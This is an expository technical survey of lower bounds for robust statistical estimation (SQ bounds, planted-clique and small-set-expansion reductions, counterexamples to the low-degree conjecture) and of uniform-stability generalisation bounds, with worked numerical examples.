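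Matching moments makes the data look Gaussian from almost every direction. If an algorithm projects the data onto a direction u, the projection is c·a + √(1−c²)·g, where c = u·v, a is the hidden value and g is Gaussian noise. For the fair coin, the fourth moment of this projection is 3 − 2c⁴, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. It is 1 when u = v and 2.9998 when c = 0.1. In 10,000 dimensions, c is typically about 0.01 for a random direction, and the fourth moment then differs from 3 by only 0.00000002. When the first m moments match, the projection's difference from a Gaussian shrinks at least as fast as c^(m+1).

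A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. Any of them could be the hidden direction v, and the proof shows that a single query can distinguish only a few of them from pure Gaussian data. For all the others, the oracle can return the Gaussian average, so each answer rules out few directions. An SQ algorithm therefore needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance as small as roughly d^(−(m+1)/4), which corresponds to about d^((m+1)/2) data points.

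| Hidden distribution | Moments matched | Order of data points | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | 3 | d² | 10⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Three values | 5 | d³ | 10⁶ | 10¹² |
| Four values | 7 | d⁴ | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |

For any fixed m, these requirements are still polynomial in d. An algorithm can compare all products of m+1 coordinates with their Gaussian averages, using about d^(m+1) queries. Ruling out polynomial-time SQ algorithms therefore requires letting m grow with d.

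For example, if A is a mixture of k narrow Gaussians, the data in d dimensions form k parallel layers, which Diakonikolas and colleagues compare to pancakes. The layers hardly overlap, and with unlimited computation, about k log d data points are enough to learn the mixture. But an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d^−Ω(k). This helps explain why the algorithms for arbitrary mixtures are efficient only when the number of components is fixed.

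### The mean of a Gaussian

Applying the construction to robust mean estimation requires an adversary to make a Gaussian with a non-zero mean along v resemble one with mean zero. Under contamination in total variation distance, the adversary can both remove and add data.

Suppose the true mean along v is 0.054 and the adversary controls 1% of the data. It moves the highest 1% of the values along v, which average 2.72, to −2.68. The mean along v is now 0 and the variance is 1, as for a standard Gaussian. The filter detects no excess variance and returns an estimate that is wrong by 0.054. The median along v would be wrong by only 0.025, but computing it requires knowing v.

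The third moment along v is now −0.24 instead of 0, so an algorithm that checked third moments could find the corruption. The adversary can also match the third moment and some higher moments, but only if the true mean is closer to zero. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that an adversary who alters a fraction η of the data can match m moments while hiding a mean of order η√log(1/η)/m². In their construction, the adversary leaves the tails of the clean distribution unchanged and adds a polynomial of degree m to the density in the middle. The moment conditions determine the polynomial, and most of the proof shows that it is small enough.

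By this formula, an algorithm that reaches an error of order η must detect corruption that matches about log^(1/4)(1/η) moments, so an SQ algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(log^(1/4)(1/η))). The magnitude of the exponent grows without limit as η tends to zero. The same is true for any error smaller than η√log(1/η) by a factor of a fixed power of log(1/η). The filter's error is therefore essentially the best an SQ algorithm can achieve in time polynomial in both d and 1/η.

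Diakonikolas and colleagues also extended the filter to higher moments, which gives an error of order η in time d^O(√log(1/η)), ignoring factors that depend only on η. For any fixed η, this is polynomial in d. The exponents in the two bounds grow very slowly as η shrinks. Ignoring constants, they are 1.5 and 2.1 at 1% corruption, and 1.9 and 3.7 when one point in a million is corrupted. The possible reduction in error is also small, about a factor of two at 1% corruption, so this gap matters more in theory than in practice.

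The lower bound also holds under strong contamination, but not under Huber contamination, where the adversary can only add data. In the example, the adversary had to remove the top 1% to bring the variance back to 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite concurrent work that gives a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order η under Huber contamination. With unlimited computation, the best error has the same order in both models, so the adversary's ability to remove data matters here only for fast algorithms.

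A similar gap exists for estimating the covariance of a Gaussian with error measured in spectral norm, which is the largest error in the variance along any direction. The best possible error is again of order η, but under total variation contamination, efficient SQ algorithms cannot do substantially better than η log(1/η), which is 0.046 at 1% corruption.

### Gaps in the amount of data

Even a rough estimate of the covariance appears to require much more data if the algorithm has to be fast. With unlimited computing, about d data points are enough to estimate the variance in every direction to within a factor of two, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need about d².

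The hard case has a simple form. Suppose the clean variance is 1/9 along v and 1 in every other direction, and η = 10%. Huber's adversary adds two equal groups of outliers, centred at 2.83 and −2.83 along v, each with variance 1. The total variance along v is then

0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 × (8 + 1) = 1.

The data are symmetric, so the first and third moments are zero, and the first three moments now match those of a standard Gaussian. The fourth is 11.5 instead of 3. An algorithm that does not find v will estimate the variance along v as 1, nine times its true value. By the general bound for three matched moments, a statistical query (SQ) algorithm in d dimensions needs nearly d² data points or exponentially many queries. In 10,000 dimensions, d² is about 100 million points instead of 10,000, ignoring constants.

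When estimating a sparse mean, with at most k of its d coordinates non-zero, corruption alone creates a gap between the amounts of data that slow and fast algorithms need. With clean data, keeping the k largest coordinates of the sample mean is fast and needs only about k log d points for a fixed accuracy. With corrupted data, this many points are still enough for an exponential-time algorithm, but the known fast algorithms need about k² log d. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that an SQ algorithm needs either nearly k² points or a number of queries that grows faster than any polynomial, provided k is small compared with √d.

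In this case the adversary matches only the mean. For example, if 90% of the data are centred at 1 along v and the other 10% at −9, the overall mean is 0. The variance along v is 10, which would reveal the outliers in a large sample. But suppose d = 100,000 and k = 100, so that k log d is about 1,150. With only 1,150 points, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is about 106 even for clean data, so a variance of 10 does not stand out. An algorithm could look only at directions that involve 100 coordinates, but there are too many of these to search. Ignoring constants, the bound of k² is about 10,000 points.

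Both of these gaps persist under Huber contamination.

Some robust problems require more data regardless of computing time. One example is testing whether the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian is zero or at least some fixed distance from zero. With clean data, about √d points are enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same hidden-direction data to prove that corrupting a small constant fraction of the points raises this to order d for every algorithm, however slow. In 10,000 dimensions, the requirement rises from about 100 points to 10,000.

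### Data that go missing selectively

Sometimes data are missing rather than false. People with depression, for example, are more likely to return incomplete questionnaires. In *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (July 2026), Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas studied a model in which an adversary chooses the probability that each data point x goes missing. This probability may depend on x but may not exceed η. The task is again to estimate the mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance.

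This adversary is much weaker than Huber's. With enough data, an estimator can make the error as small as desired, even when η is above one half, because the adversary must leave at least a fraction 1−η of the original density at every point. If two Gaussians have means δ apart, the ratio of their densities grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Beyond a distance of about log(1/(1−η))/δ, the ratio is too large for the adversary to hide. With η = 10% and δ = 0.05, this distance is 2.1 standard deviations.

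In one dimension, an algorithm can therefore find the mean by counting points in the tails. Let K = (log(1/(1−η))/δ)². Earlier work had shown that the number of data points needed for an error of δ in d dimensions is of order

d/(δ²(1−η)) + e^Θ(K).

But the only known method in many dimensions was to examine the tails in exponentially many directions.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that SQ algorithms cannot avoid a much higher cost. Their adversary uses half of its budget to make the observed data along v look exactly Gaussian out to roughly the distance at which hiding becomes impossible. The remaining differences are in the far tails and have little effect on the low moments. A small adjustment near the centre then makes about K moments match exactly, up to a logarithmic factor. An SQ algorithm therefore needs exponentially many queries or about d^Ω(K) data points, again up to a logarithmic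 factor in the exponent. (Regression with clean inputs and corrupted responses has a gap of the same form.)

Suppose d = 100, η = 10% and all the hidden constants are 1. Reaching an error of 0.05 then takes about 44,000 points with unlimited computing and about 800 million with an SQ algorithm. Halving the error multiplies K by four and raises the two figures to about 50 million and 10³⁵. The true constants could change these numbers greatly, but not how they grow.

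The same paper gives an algorithm whose sample size nearly matches the lower bound:

1. Compute a rough estimate of the mean and shift the data so that this estimate is at zero. If most of the data may be missing, use a list-decodable method and then select a good candidate from the list.
2. Estimate all moments up to order about K.
3. Find the directions in which some moment differs noticeably from a Gaussian's. In every other direction, the rough estimate must already be accurate.
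4. Search exhaustively within the space that these directions span.

Step 3 is hard to do exactly, so the algorithm arranges each set of moments in a matrix and uses the matrix's largest singular values, which are fast to compute. The resulting space can contain a few unnecessary directions, but its dimension depends only on η and δ, not on d, which makes the final search possible in principle.

The algorithm needs (Kd)^O(K)/η² data points, so the power of d is of order K, as in the lower bound. But the running time includes a factor of exp(e^Õ(K)/η²), which is about 10^3,700 when η = 10%, δ = 0.05 and the hidden constants are 1. The result nearly settles how the amount of data must grow with the dimension, but does not provide a practical method.

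### From hidden cliques to sparse means

An SQ lower bound leaves open whether some other kind of algorithm could succeed. A reduction covers every kind of algorithm, but it depends on the assumption that another problem is hard.

Brennan and Bresler start from the planted clique problem. An algorithm is given a graph with N vertices in which each pair was connected with probability 1/2. In some cases, K vertices chosen at random were then all connected to one another, forming a clique. The algorithm must decide whether this clique was added. Exhaustive search works once K is slightly above 2 log₂ N, because a random graph is unlikely to contain such a large clique. The known polynomial-time algorithms need K to be at least of order √N. For a million vertices, these thresholds are about 40 and 1,000. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm works when K is much smaller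 than √N.

For robust problems, Brennan and Bresler needed the slightly stronger assumption that the clique problem stays hard even when the algorithm receives a hint about where the clique is. In one version, the vertices come in K equal groups and the clique contains exactly one vertex from each. With a million vertices and a clique of 100, this hint reduces the uncertainty about the clique's position only from about 1,470 bits to 1,330. The reduction to sparse mean estimation uses a related version in which the vertices form two sets and edges run only between them.

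The reduction converts any such graph into a data set in polynomial time. If the graph contains a planted clique, the result is a corrupted sample from a Gaussian with a sparse mean. A fast and accurate robust estimator would therefore detect the clique. Under the assumption, no efficient algorithm can estimate a k-sparse mean to within τ from substantially fewer than

k²η²/τ⁴

data points, if k is well below √d and η meets a technical condition. For a constant corruption rate and a constant error, this is the same k² as in the SQ bound. If τ is of order η, it is k²/η², which matches the known algorithms up to logarithmic factors. The formula also shows how the cost depends on both η and τ, which the SQ bound did not.

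Brennan and Bresler designed their reduction so that the unknown position of the clique determines which data points are outliers. If the reduction instead turned the graph into clean data with a sparse mean and then corrupted a fraction η of the points, whoever ran it would know which points were false and could discard them, leaving only the clean problem, which is easy. The data from their reduction have the same form as in the SQ lower bound, with a large group on one side of zero and a small, distant group on the other.

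In 2020, nobody had derived this gap from the ordinary planted clique conjecture, without the hint.

### Worst-case hardness with well-behaved data

If the clean data could follow any distribution with bounded moments, the problem is partly a worst-case one, because the algorithm must succeed on the least convenient distribution. This makes it possible to use worst-case assumptions after all, as Hopkins and Li (2019) do in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*

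With unlimited computing, a bound on the p-th moment lowers the error from order √η to order η^(1−1/p). As of 2019, no known polynomial-time algorithm improved on √η without further assumptions, and Hopkins and Tiegel's 2026 algorithm does so only at low corruption rates.

SQ lower bounds cannot explain this gap because the SQ model counts only the queries and their tolerance, not the computation done on the answers. For any fixed p, an SQ algorithm can measure all the relevant moments with polynomially many queries of moderate tolerance, but the known ways to compute an accurate mean from the answers take exponential time.

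Hopkins and Li instead use the small set expansion problem. In a graph where every vertex has the same number of neighbours, the expansion of a set of vertices is the probability that a random step from a random vertex in the set leads out of it. In a social network, a group whose members are friends almost only with one another has expansion near 0. The small set expansion hypothesis is that, for sets containing a fixed, sufficiently small fraction of the vertices, it is NP-hard to tell whether some such set has expansion near 0 or every such set has expansion near 1.

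The reduction turns each vertex into a data point, using the eigenvectors of the graph's random-walk matrix. The data have variance 1 in every direction. If 1% of the vertices form a nearly closed group, their points lie on average about 10 from the centre in a common direction, so they shift the mean by 0.1. These points cannot be detected from the variance, but they make the fourth moment in that direction very large. If there is no such group, no small set of points shifts the mean nearly as much. Hopkins and Li add a smoothing step so that, when no such group exists, any fixed number of moments, such as the first 100, satisfy Gaussian-like bounds.

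An algorithm that could certify a small fourth moment in every direction would solve the small set expansion problem. This is evidence against one approach to robust estimation, because the algorithms that use higher moments rely on such certificates. But it does not show that estimating the mean is hard, since another algorithm might not need a certificate.

Hopkins and Li study estimation itself under a weaker condition on the clean data, called resilience. A distribution is resilient if removing any fraction η of it moves the mean only slightly. This is the condition on the mean from the definition of a stable set, without the condition on the variance. With unlimited computing, resilience is enough to achieve an error of the same order as that small movement. Hopkins and Li prove that a polynomial-time algorithm that could use any such condition to reach an error well below √η would refute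 a stronger form of the small set expansion hypothesis, unless P = NP.

In the stronger form, the graph has at most one nearly closed group of the given size, and every group that does not overlap it has expansion near 1. The points from the nearly closed group can then act as outliers, while the rest act as resilient clean data. Hopkins and Li described this hypothesis as plausible but nonstandard. They knew of no algorithmic technique that could refute it, and they left open whether the ordinary hypothesis would be enough.

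## How reliable the hardness evidence is

A lower bound for statistical query (SQ) algorithms or for low-degree polynomials is a theorem about one class of algorithms. To conclude that no efficient algorithm exists, researchers need a further assumption. Counterexamples from 2025 and 2026 refuted the most precise version of that assumption.

The two kinds of bound are also not independent. *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) describes a theorem that, under suitable conditions, turns a bound for one class into a bound for the other. Proving both bounds for a problem may therefore give little more evidence of hardness than proving one.

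### The low-degree method

The method concerns the task of telling two distributions apart. The null distribution Q is pure noise, such as a random graph, and the planted distribution P contains a hidden structure, such as a clique. An algorithm computes a polynomial f of the data and decides according to its value. The low-degree advantage is the best separation that any polynomial of degree at most ℓ achieves:

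Adv(ℓ) = maximum over f of (mean of f under P − mean of f under Q) / (standard deviation of f under Q)

The number of edges in a graph is a polynomial of degree 1 in the variables that record which edges are present. The number of triangles has degree 3, because it is a sum of products of three such variables. In a random graph with a million vertices, the number of edges has a standard deviation of about 354,000. A planted clique of 1,000 vertices adds about 250,000 edges, or 0.7 standard deviations, and a clique of 10,000 vertices adds about 25 million edges, or 71 standard deviations. Counting edges therefore reveals the larger clique but not the smaller one.

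A polynomial of fixed degree has polynomially many terms, so a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time. It is uncertain whether, conversely, polynomials of degree about log N can do whatever fast algorithms can on a problem of size N. The logarithm arises, for example, when detecting a large eigenvalue. The sum of the ℓ-th powers of a matrix's eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree ℓ in its entries. Suppose a matrix with 10,000 rows has eigenvalues between −1 and 1 under Q, and the hidden structure adds one at 1.1. Since 1.1⁹⁸ is more than 10,000, degree 98 is enough for that eigenvalue to contribute more to the sum than all the others combined.

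In a 2018 thesis, Samuel Hopkins turned the claim into the low-degree conjecture. It applies when the entries of the data are independent under Q and relabelling the vertices does not change P. Under the conjecture, if the advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log N, such as (log N)^1.1, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell Q from a noisy version of P, in which random values replace a small constant fraction of the entries. In a more general version, a bounded advantage up to degree ℓ rules out running times below e^ℓ, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

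The argument that a particular problem is hard then has this form:

1. Low-degree polynomials can imitate nearly every fast method known for such problems.
2. The problem is a natural one, and it remains solvable in principle when the data are noisy.
3. The methods that beat low-degree polynomials rely on exact algebraic structure, which noise destroys.
4. So if low-degree polynomials fail, no efficient algorithm exists.

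### Exceptions that noise destroys

Suppose each of n equations gives the sum, modulo 2, of three out of N unknown bits. Under Q the sums are random, and under P they all agree with a hidden solution. Gaussian elimination, the school method for linear equations, distinguishes P from Q once n is well above N. Low-degree polynomials fail until n reaches about N^(3/2), which is a million equations for 10,000 unknowns.

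But elimination adds many equations together, so errors accumulate. If 1% of the answers are wrong, the sum of 100 equations is right only 57% of the time, and the sum of 1,000 is right about half the time, the same as guessing. Researchers believe the noisy problem is hard below N^(3/2).

The hidden-direction data behind many robust lower bounds have a similar exception. If the component along the secret direction is always exactly −1 or +1, low-degree polynomials need about d² data points in d dimensions. Lattice reduction, a method for finding short vectors in a regular grid of points, needs only d+1. In 10,000 dimensions, that is 10,001 points instead of about 100 million. But this method also fails if the values are slightly inexact, as they are in the lower-bound proofs, which replace each value with a narrow Gaussian.

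Tolerance to noise is an imperfect guide to which problems belong in the theory. Wein notes that planted clique, the starting point for many hardness proofs, does not meet Hopkins's noise condition because randomly changing edges breaks up the clique.

### Codes that survive noise

Error-correcting codes, which are designed to undo noise, give stronger counterexamples. In a suitable code, any small set of bits from a random codeword looks like independent coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish the codeword from random bits, but a decoder can quickly recognise it even when it is slightly corrupted. The first examples, from 2021, did not refute the conjecture because the order of the bits matters in a code, which violates the symmetry condition.

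*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) refutes a related belief, held by many researchers, that noisy equations modulo 2 are hard to solve because of expansion. Expansion means that any small set of equations involves many different unknowns, which prevents small sets from cancelling out. Small sets of answers therefore look random, and low-degree polynomials fail. Błasiok and colleagues built systems with nearly the best possible expansion whose equations also form a Reed–Muller code, which has fast decoders. Their algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of equations and works even when a third of the answers are wrong.

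The example does not apply to the standard problem with random equations, because each of its equations involves many more than three unknowns, the number of equations grows faster than any fixed power of the number of unknowns, and the system lacks the symmetry that Hopkins required.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) had already given a construction that meets all of Hopkins's conditions. Its planted graph hides a random polynomial p over a finite field. About 2 log₂ N of the vertices are special. For each of about N/2 other vertices, the edges to the special vertices encode in binary a random point a and the value p(a). Fair coin tosses determine all other edges, and a random shuffle of the vertices hides which ones are special.

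The degree of p is so high that small sets of edges contain no information, and the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to nearly degree N. The general conjecture therefore predicts a nearly exponential running time. But an algorithm can try every choice of special vertices and run a decoder that finds p even when noise has corrupted most of the values. This takes N^O(log N) steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. For 1,000 vertices, there are about 10⁶⁰ choices.

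That left the polynomial-time conjecture standing until July 2026, when Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted it too. For any fixed power of log N, Mao constructs symmetric random graphs for which the advantage is exactly zero up to that degree. A simple test still tells them from purely random graphs:

1. Choose a few vertices as anchors, in proportion to log N, and √N other vertices.
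2. For each of the others, list its edges to the anchors as bits, together with the products of these bits in small groups.
3. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether the √N lists are linearly dependent modulo 2.

In a random graph, the lists are almost always linearly independent. In the planted graph, each vertex has a hidden string of bits whose length is proportional to log N, and a low-degree polynomial in those bits determines whether the vertex has an edge to any given anchor. Products of a few low-degree polynomials still have fairly low degree, so the lists lie in a space too small for all of them to be linearly independent.

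The test still works under noise because each list uses few edges. If each list uses 50 edges and noise replaces 1% of all edges, about 60% of the lists remain intact, and these intact lists are still dependent. The running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

Gaussian elimination can sometimes tolerate noise, so noise does not always rule out algebraic methods. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that remains easy to detect after noise is added, but nobody has yet found a natural condition that does this. Mao reached the final construction in discussion with the AI model GPT 5.6.

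### Points concentrated in a small region

The low-degree method fails on a problem from robust statistics that involves no codes. In robust subspace recovery, a fraction α of the data lies on an unknown low-dimensional subspace, such as a line through the origin, and the rest is spread over all d dimensions. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) studies the task of detecting whether such a subspace exists.

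The null data have random directions and widely varying lengths. Each point has its own scale λ, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and every coordinate of the point is then drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation |λ|. In the simplest planted version, a fraction α of the points is exactly at the origin. If d = 10,000, α = 1% and there are 921 points, about nine of them are at the origin. The null distribution never puts a point there, so a single pass through the data is enough to distinguish planted data from null data.

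Low-degree polynomials fail because they depend on moments, which distant points dominate. A point at the origin adds nothing to these moments, so moving 1% of the data there lowers each moment by only 1%. With 921 points, the average squared length has a sampling error of about 5%, which hides the change.

The varying lengths are essential. If the null data were standard Gaussian, nearly all points would have almost the same length, and the sampling error would be only 0.05%, so the same 1% drop would be obvious.

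Jia and Vijayaraghavan extend this argument to all low-degree polynomials. Under the null distribution, the value of a degree-ℓ polynomial at the origin is always within order √ℓ standard deviations of its mean. With n data points, the advantage is therefore at most

√((1 + C²α²ℓ)ⁿ − 1)

for some constant C. It stays bounded while ℓ is at most of order 1/(α²n). If α shrinks as a power of d, and n is just large enough for some planted points to appear, this limit is of order d^Ω(1). The general conjecture would then predict a running time exponential in a power of d, but the actual test takes about nd steps.

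In a second version, the planted points lie along a hidden line. All moments up to order about √(log d/log log d) can then match those of the null data exactly, so polynomials up to that degree have no advantage in telling the two apart, however many points there are. An algorithm can still find the line by checking every pair of points for two that are nearly parallel. In 10,000 dimensions, two random directions are typically within one degree of a right angle, so a parallel pair stands out. If 1% of 500 points lie on the line, about five do, and there are only 124,750 pairs to check. If the planted points lie in a hidden subspace of dimension q instead, the algorithm checks groups of q+1 points for near linear dependence.

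For a line, this algorithm tolerates an adversary who sees the data and moves every point by up to a sixteenth of its length. It also tolerates null data replacing any fixed fraction of the sample below 100%, if the sample is large enough.

Hopkins's exact conjecture does not cover this example, because the coordinates of a null point share the scale λ and so are not independent. But researchers often apply the method outside the conjecture's conditions. Buhai and colleagues give another such example, in which the largest eigenvalue separates two kinds of random matrix but low-degree polynomials do not. The hidden structure raises that eigenvalue only very slightly. In the earlier calculation, lowering the eigenvalue from 1.1 to 1.0001 would raise the required degree from 98 to about 92,000.

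SQ algorithms may have a similar weakness. One query for the fraction of points near the origin solves the first version of subspace recovery. But Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that efficient SQ algorithms fail on the hidden line, because a query averages over individual points while the successful algorithm compares points with each other.

The pairwise test does not weaken the hidden-direction lower bounds. The data in those bounds are Gaussian in every direction but one, so the points in a small group are almost perpendicular to one another.

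### Where the method deserves trust

Despite the counterexamples, the method still has a good record on standard problems. Wein lists dozens, including planted clique, sparse principal component analysis, community detection and Gaussian mixtures, on which low-degree polynomials fail at roughly the same point as the best known fast algorithms. For planted clique, polynomials of degree 1 succeed when the clique is much larger than √N, and even those of degree nearly (log N)² fail when it is much smaller.

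This record shows that the method predicts the limits of known algorithms, which may not be the limits of all algorithms. Predictions of exact exponential running times have less support. Wein knew of no proof that polynomials of degree well above log N match the algorithms that take more than polynomial time.

Wein trusts the low-degree method most for problems like those on the list, which are symmetric, tolerate noise, and have fully specified distributions with well-behaved moments. The method is known to be risky for heavy-tailed data, which matters in robust statistics. Wein also recommends proving that low-degree polynomials succeed where the problem is easy, because otherwise their failure elsewhere is little evidence of hardness.

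Buhai and colleagues add that, for a problem like planted clique, decades of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm are perhaps as strong a sign of hardness as any. A new problem has no such history. For example, *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate a Gaussian mean while protecting individuals' privacy. At a fixed level of privacy, the extra error is about d/n with unlimited computing and (d/n)^(3/4) for the paper's fast algorithm. For d = 100 and n = 10,000, these are 0.01 and 0.03, ignoring constants. The evidence that no fast algorithm does better is a low-degree bound for a problem other researchers recently introduced, so it deserves more caution than the evidence for planted clique.

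Researchers continue to use the conjecture in modified forms. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) derives a hardness result from a generalised version, but notes that symmetry alone is not sufficient. A rigorous version exists under much stronger symmetry. According to Mao, *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) covers the case where P stays the same under any reordering of the data's entries. If the advantage then vanishes up to a high enough degree, no algorithm, however slow, can detect the structure after noise is added. Because the theorem rules out slow algorithms as well as fast ones, it cannot establish a gap between them.

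### Cryptographic assumptions as a foundation

Reductions from lattice problems avoid most of these difficulties, because they do not depend on whether a statistical problem counts as natural. Tiegel's lower bound for halfspaces under agnostic noise is one example. Its proof also uses data with a hidden direction, so some hidden-direction problems have support from outside the low-degree method. (Lattice reduction does not contradict the assumption that lattice problems are hard, because the vectors it finds can be exponentially longer than the shortest one.)

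Such reductions reach only problems with a suitable structure, and some need strong assumptions, as the lower bound for Massart noise does.

Some reductions also depend on low-degree evidence. Brennan and Bresler's result on sparse means assumes that planted clique stays hard when the algorithm receives a hint, and a low-degree bound is part of the support for that assumption. Designers of some recent cryptosystems, cited by Wein, have also used low-degree bounds to argue that their systems are secure.

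## Algorithmic stability: changing one training example

Even an uncorrupted training set is partly random, because another draw would have contained different examples. If a model depends heavily on which examples it was trained on, its performance on them is a poor guide to its performance on new data.

A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data from the same distribution as on its training data. The generalisation gap is its average loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data. Suppose an algorithm stores every training example, returns the stored label for any input it has stored and returns +1 for all other inputs. If the two labels are equally common and no input occurs twice, its error is 0 on the training data and 0.5 on new data, so the gap is 0.5.

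The usual way to bound the gap between training loss and true loss is uniform convergence, which shows that the two are close for every hypothesis in a class at once. This works only if the class is simple enough, for example if its VC dimension is small compared with the number of training examples, n. Algorithmic stability instead depends on how the algorithm responds to changes in its training data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) says stability is probably the only other widely used technique.

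### Uniform stability

An algorithm has uniform stability β if, for every data set, replacing any one example changes the loss at every point by at most β. If the algorithm makes random choices, β limits the change in its average loss over those choices. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced the idea but defined β by removing an example, so under that definition replacing one can change the loss by up to 2β. Differential privacy is a stronger form of the same idea, because it limits the change in the probability of every output.

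The table-storing algorithm has β = 1, the worst possible value for a loss between 0 and 1. Replacing a stored example labelled −1 switches the answer at that input to +1 and raises the loss there from 0 to 1.

Uniform stability β implies an expected generalisation gap of at most β. The proof swaps a training example with a new one:

1. Draw n training examples and one more example, z′, from the same distribution. Train a model on the n examples. Its expected loss at z′ is its expected loss on new data.
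2. Swap z′ with one of the training examples, z, and train a second model. Now z′ is a training example and z is not.
3. Since z and z′ come from the same distribution, the second model's expected loss at z′ equals the first model's expected loss at z, which is a training loss.
4. The two training sets differ in one example, so the two models' losses at z′ differ by at most β.
5. This holds for every training example z, so the expected loss on new data and the expected training loss differ by at most β.

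Steps 1 to 3 also imply that the expected gap exactly equals the average drop in the model's loss on an example when it is trained on that example instead of another random one.

### Ridge regression in numbers

Ridge regression chooses the parameters w that minimise the average of ½(w·x − y)² plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Suppose inputs have length at most 1 and responses lie between −1 and 1.

A rare kind of input shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose one training example has input (0, 1) and response 1, and all the others have input (1, 0). Only the rare example provides information about the second parameter, so ridge regression sets that parameter to 1/(1 + λn). Changing the example's response to −1 flips the parameter's sign and raises the loss at the original example by exactly 2/(1 + λn). Without a penalty, the loss rises by 2 regardless of how many other examples there are.

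Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, prove a general bound on how much the solution changes when one training example is replaced. The replacement alters only 1/n of the average loss, so the old solution nearly minimises the new objective. The penalty makes the objective curve upwards by at least λ in every direction, so any near-minimiser is close to the minimiser. If the loss has slope at most L, the parameters move by at most 4L/(λn), and the loss on any example changes by at most 4L²/(λn).

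In this ridge problem, w has length at most 1/√λ, because a longer w would give a higher objective value than w = 0. The slope L is therefore at most 1 + 1/√λ, which does not depend on the dimension d.

| λ | Change in the example, n = 1,000 | Change in the example, n = 10,000 | General bound on β, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.020 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.0020 | 0.069 |
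| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.00020 | 0.0016 |

A large penalty also makes the fit worse. If all the common examples have response 1, ridge regression predicts about 0.91 for them when λ = 0.1 but only 0.5 when λ = 1. A small gap does not imply a small loss, because an algorithm that ignores its data has β = 0 but is usually useless.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters using one training example at a time, chosen at random. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, compare two runs that make the same random choices on data sets differing in one example. At each step, the chance of choosing the differing example is 1/n, and that step can push the two sets of parameters apart by at most twice the step size times L. At every other step, both runs use the same example. If the loss is convex and the steps are small enough, such a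 step cannot increase the distance between them. Therefore

β ≤ (2L²/n) × (sum of all step sizes).

With L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, β is at most 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten. These bounds do not depend on the number of parameters. If the loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, the shared steps also pull the two runs together, and β stays below 2L²/(γn) no matter how long training lasts.

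For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, the shared steps can push the two runs further apart. Hardt and colleagues can still bound β if the step size at step t is at most c/t. This works because the differing example usually comes up only after many steps, when the step size is small. For losses between 0 and 1, β after T steps is of order T^(q/(q+1))/n, where q is c times the largest curvature of the loss.

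The bound depends strongly on q. With c = L = 1 and 100 passes through 10,000 examples, the full formula gives 0.28 for q = 1 but about 30 for q = 9. A bound of 30 is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The condition on the step size is also strict, since the limit for the 10,000th step is one ten-thousandth of the limit for the first. Hardt and colleagues show that some common training techniques reduce the bound. Weight decay offsets the curvature, while gradient clipping and dropout reduce the effective slope.

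### Bounds that hold with high probability

A particular training run can have a large gap even when the expected gap is small, because positive and negative gaps can cancel in the average. This matters when somebody trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest training loss, since that version may look best because of a rare large gap.

Bousquet and Elisseeff observed that replacing one example changes the gap itself by at most about 2β + 1/n. A standard inequality then limits the gap's random variation to √n times this amount. But for many convex problems, β is of order 1/√n at the best balance between fitting the data and stability, which makes the bound useless. The table compares later bounds in this case, for a million examples, β = 0.001, losses between 0 and 1, and a failure probability of δ = 1%. All unspecified constants are set to 1.

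| Year | Source | Order of the bound on the gap | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Bousquet and Elisseeff | (β√n + 1/√n)·√log(1/δ) | 2.1 |
| 2018 | Feldman and Vondrák | (√β + 1/√n)·√log(1/δ) | 0.070 |
| 2019 | Feldman and Vondrák | β·log n·log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.26 |
| 2019 | Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy | β·log n·log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.066 |
| 2026 | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | β·log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.0068 |

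*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) gave the first improvement. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) gave a bound that shrinks faster as n grows, but its logarithms make it larger than the 2018 bound at a million examples. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) gave a shorter proof and a smaller bound.

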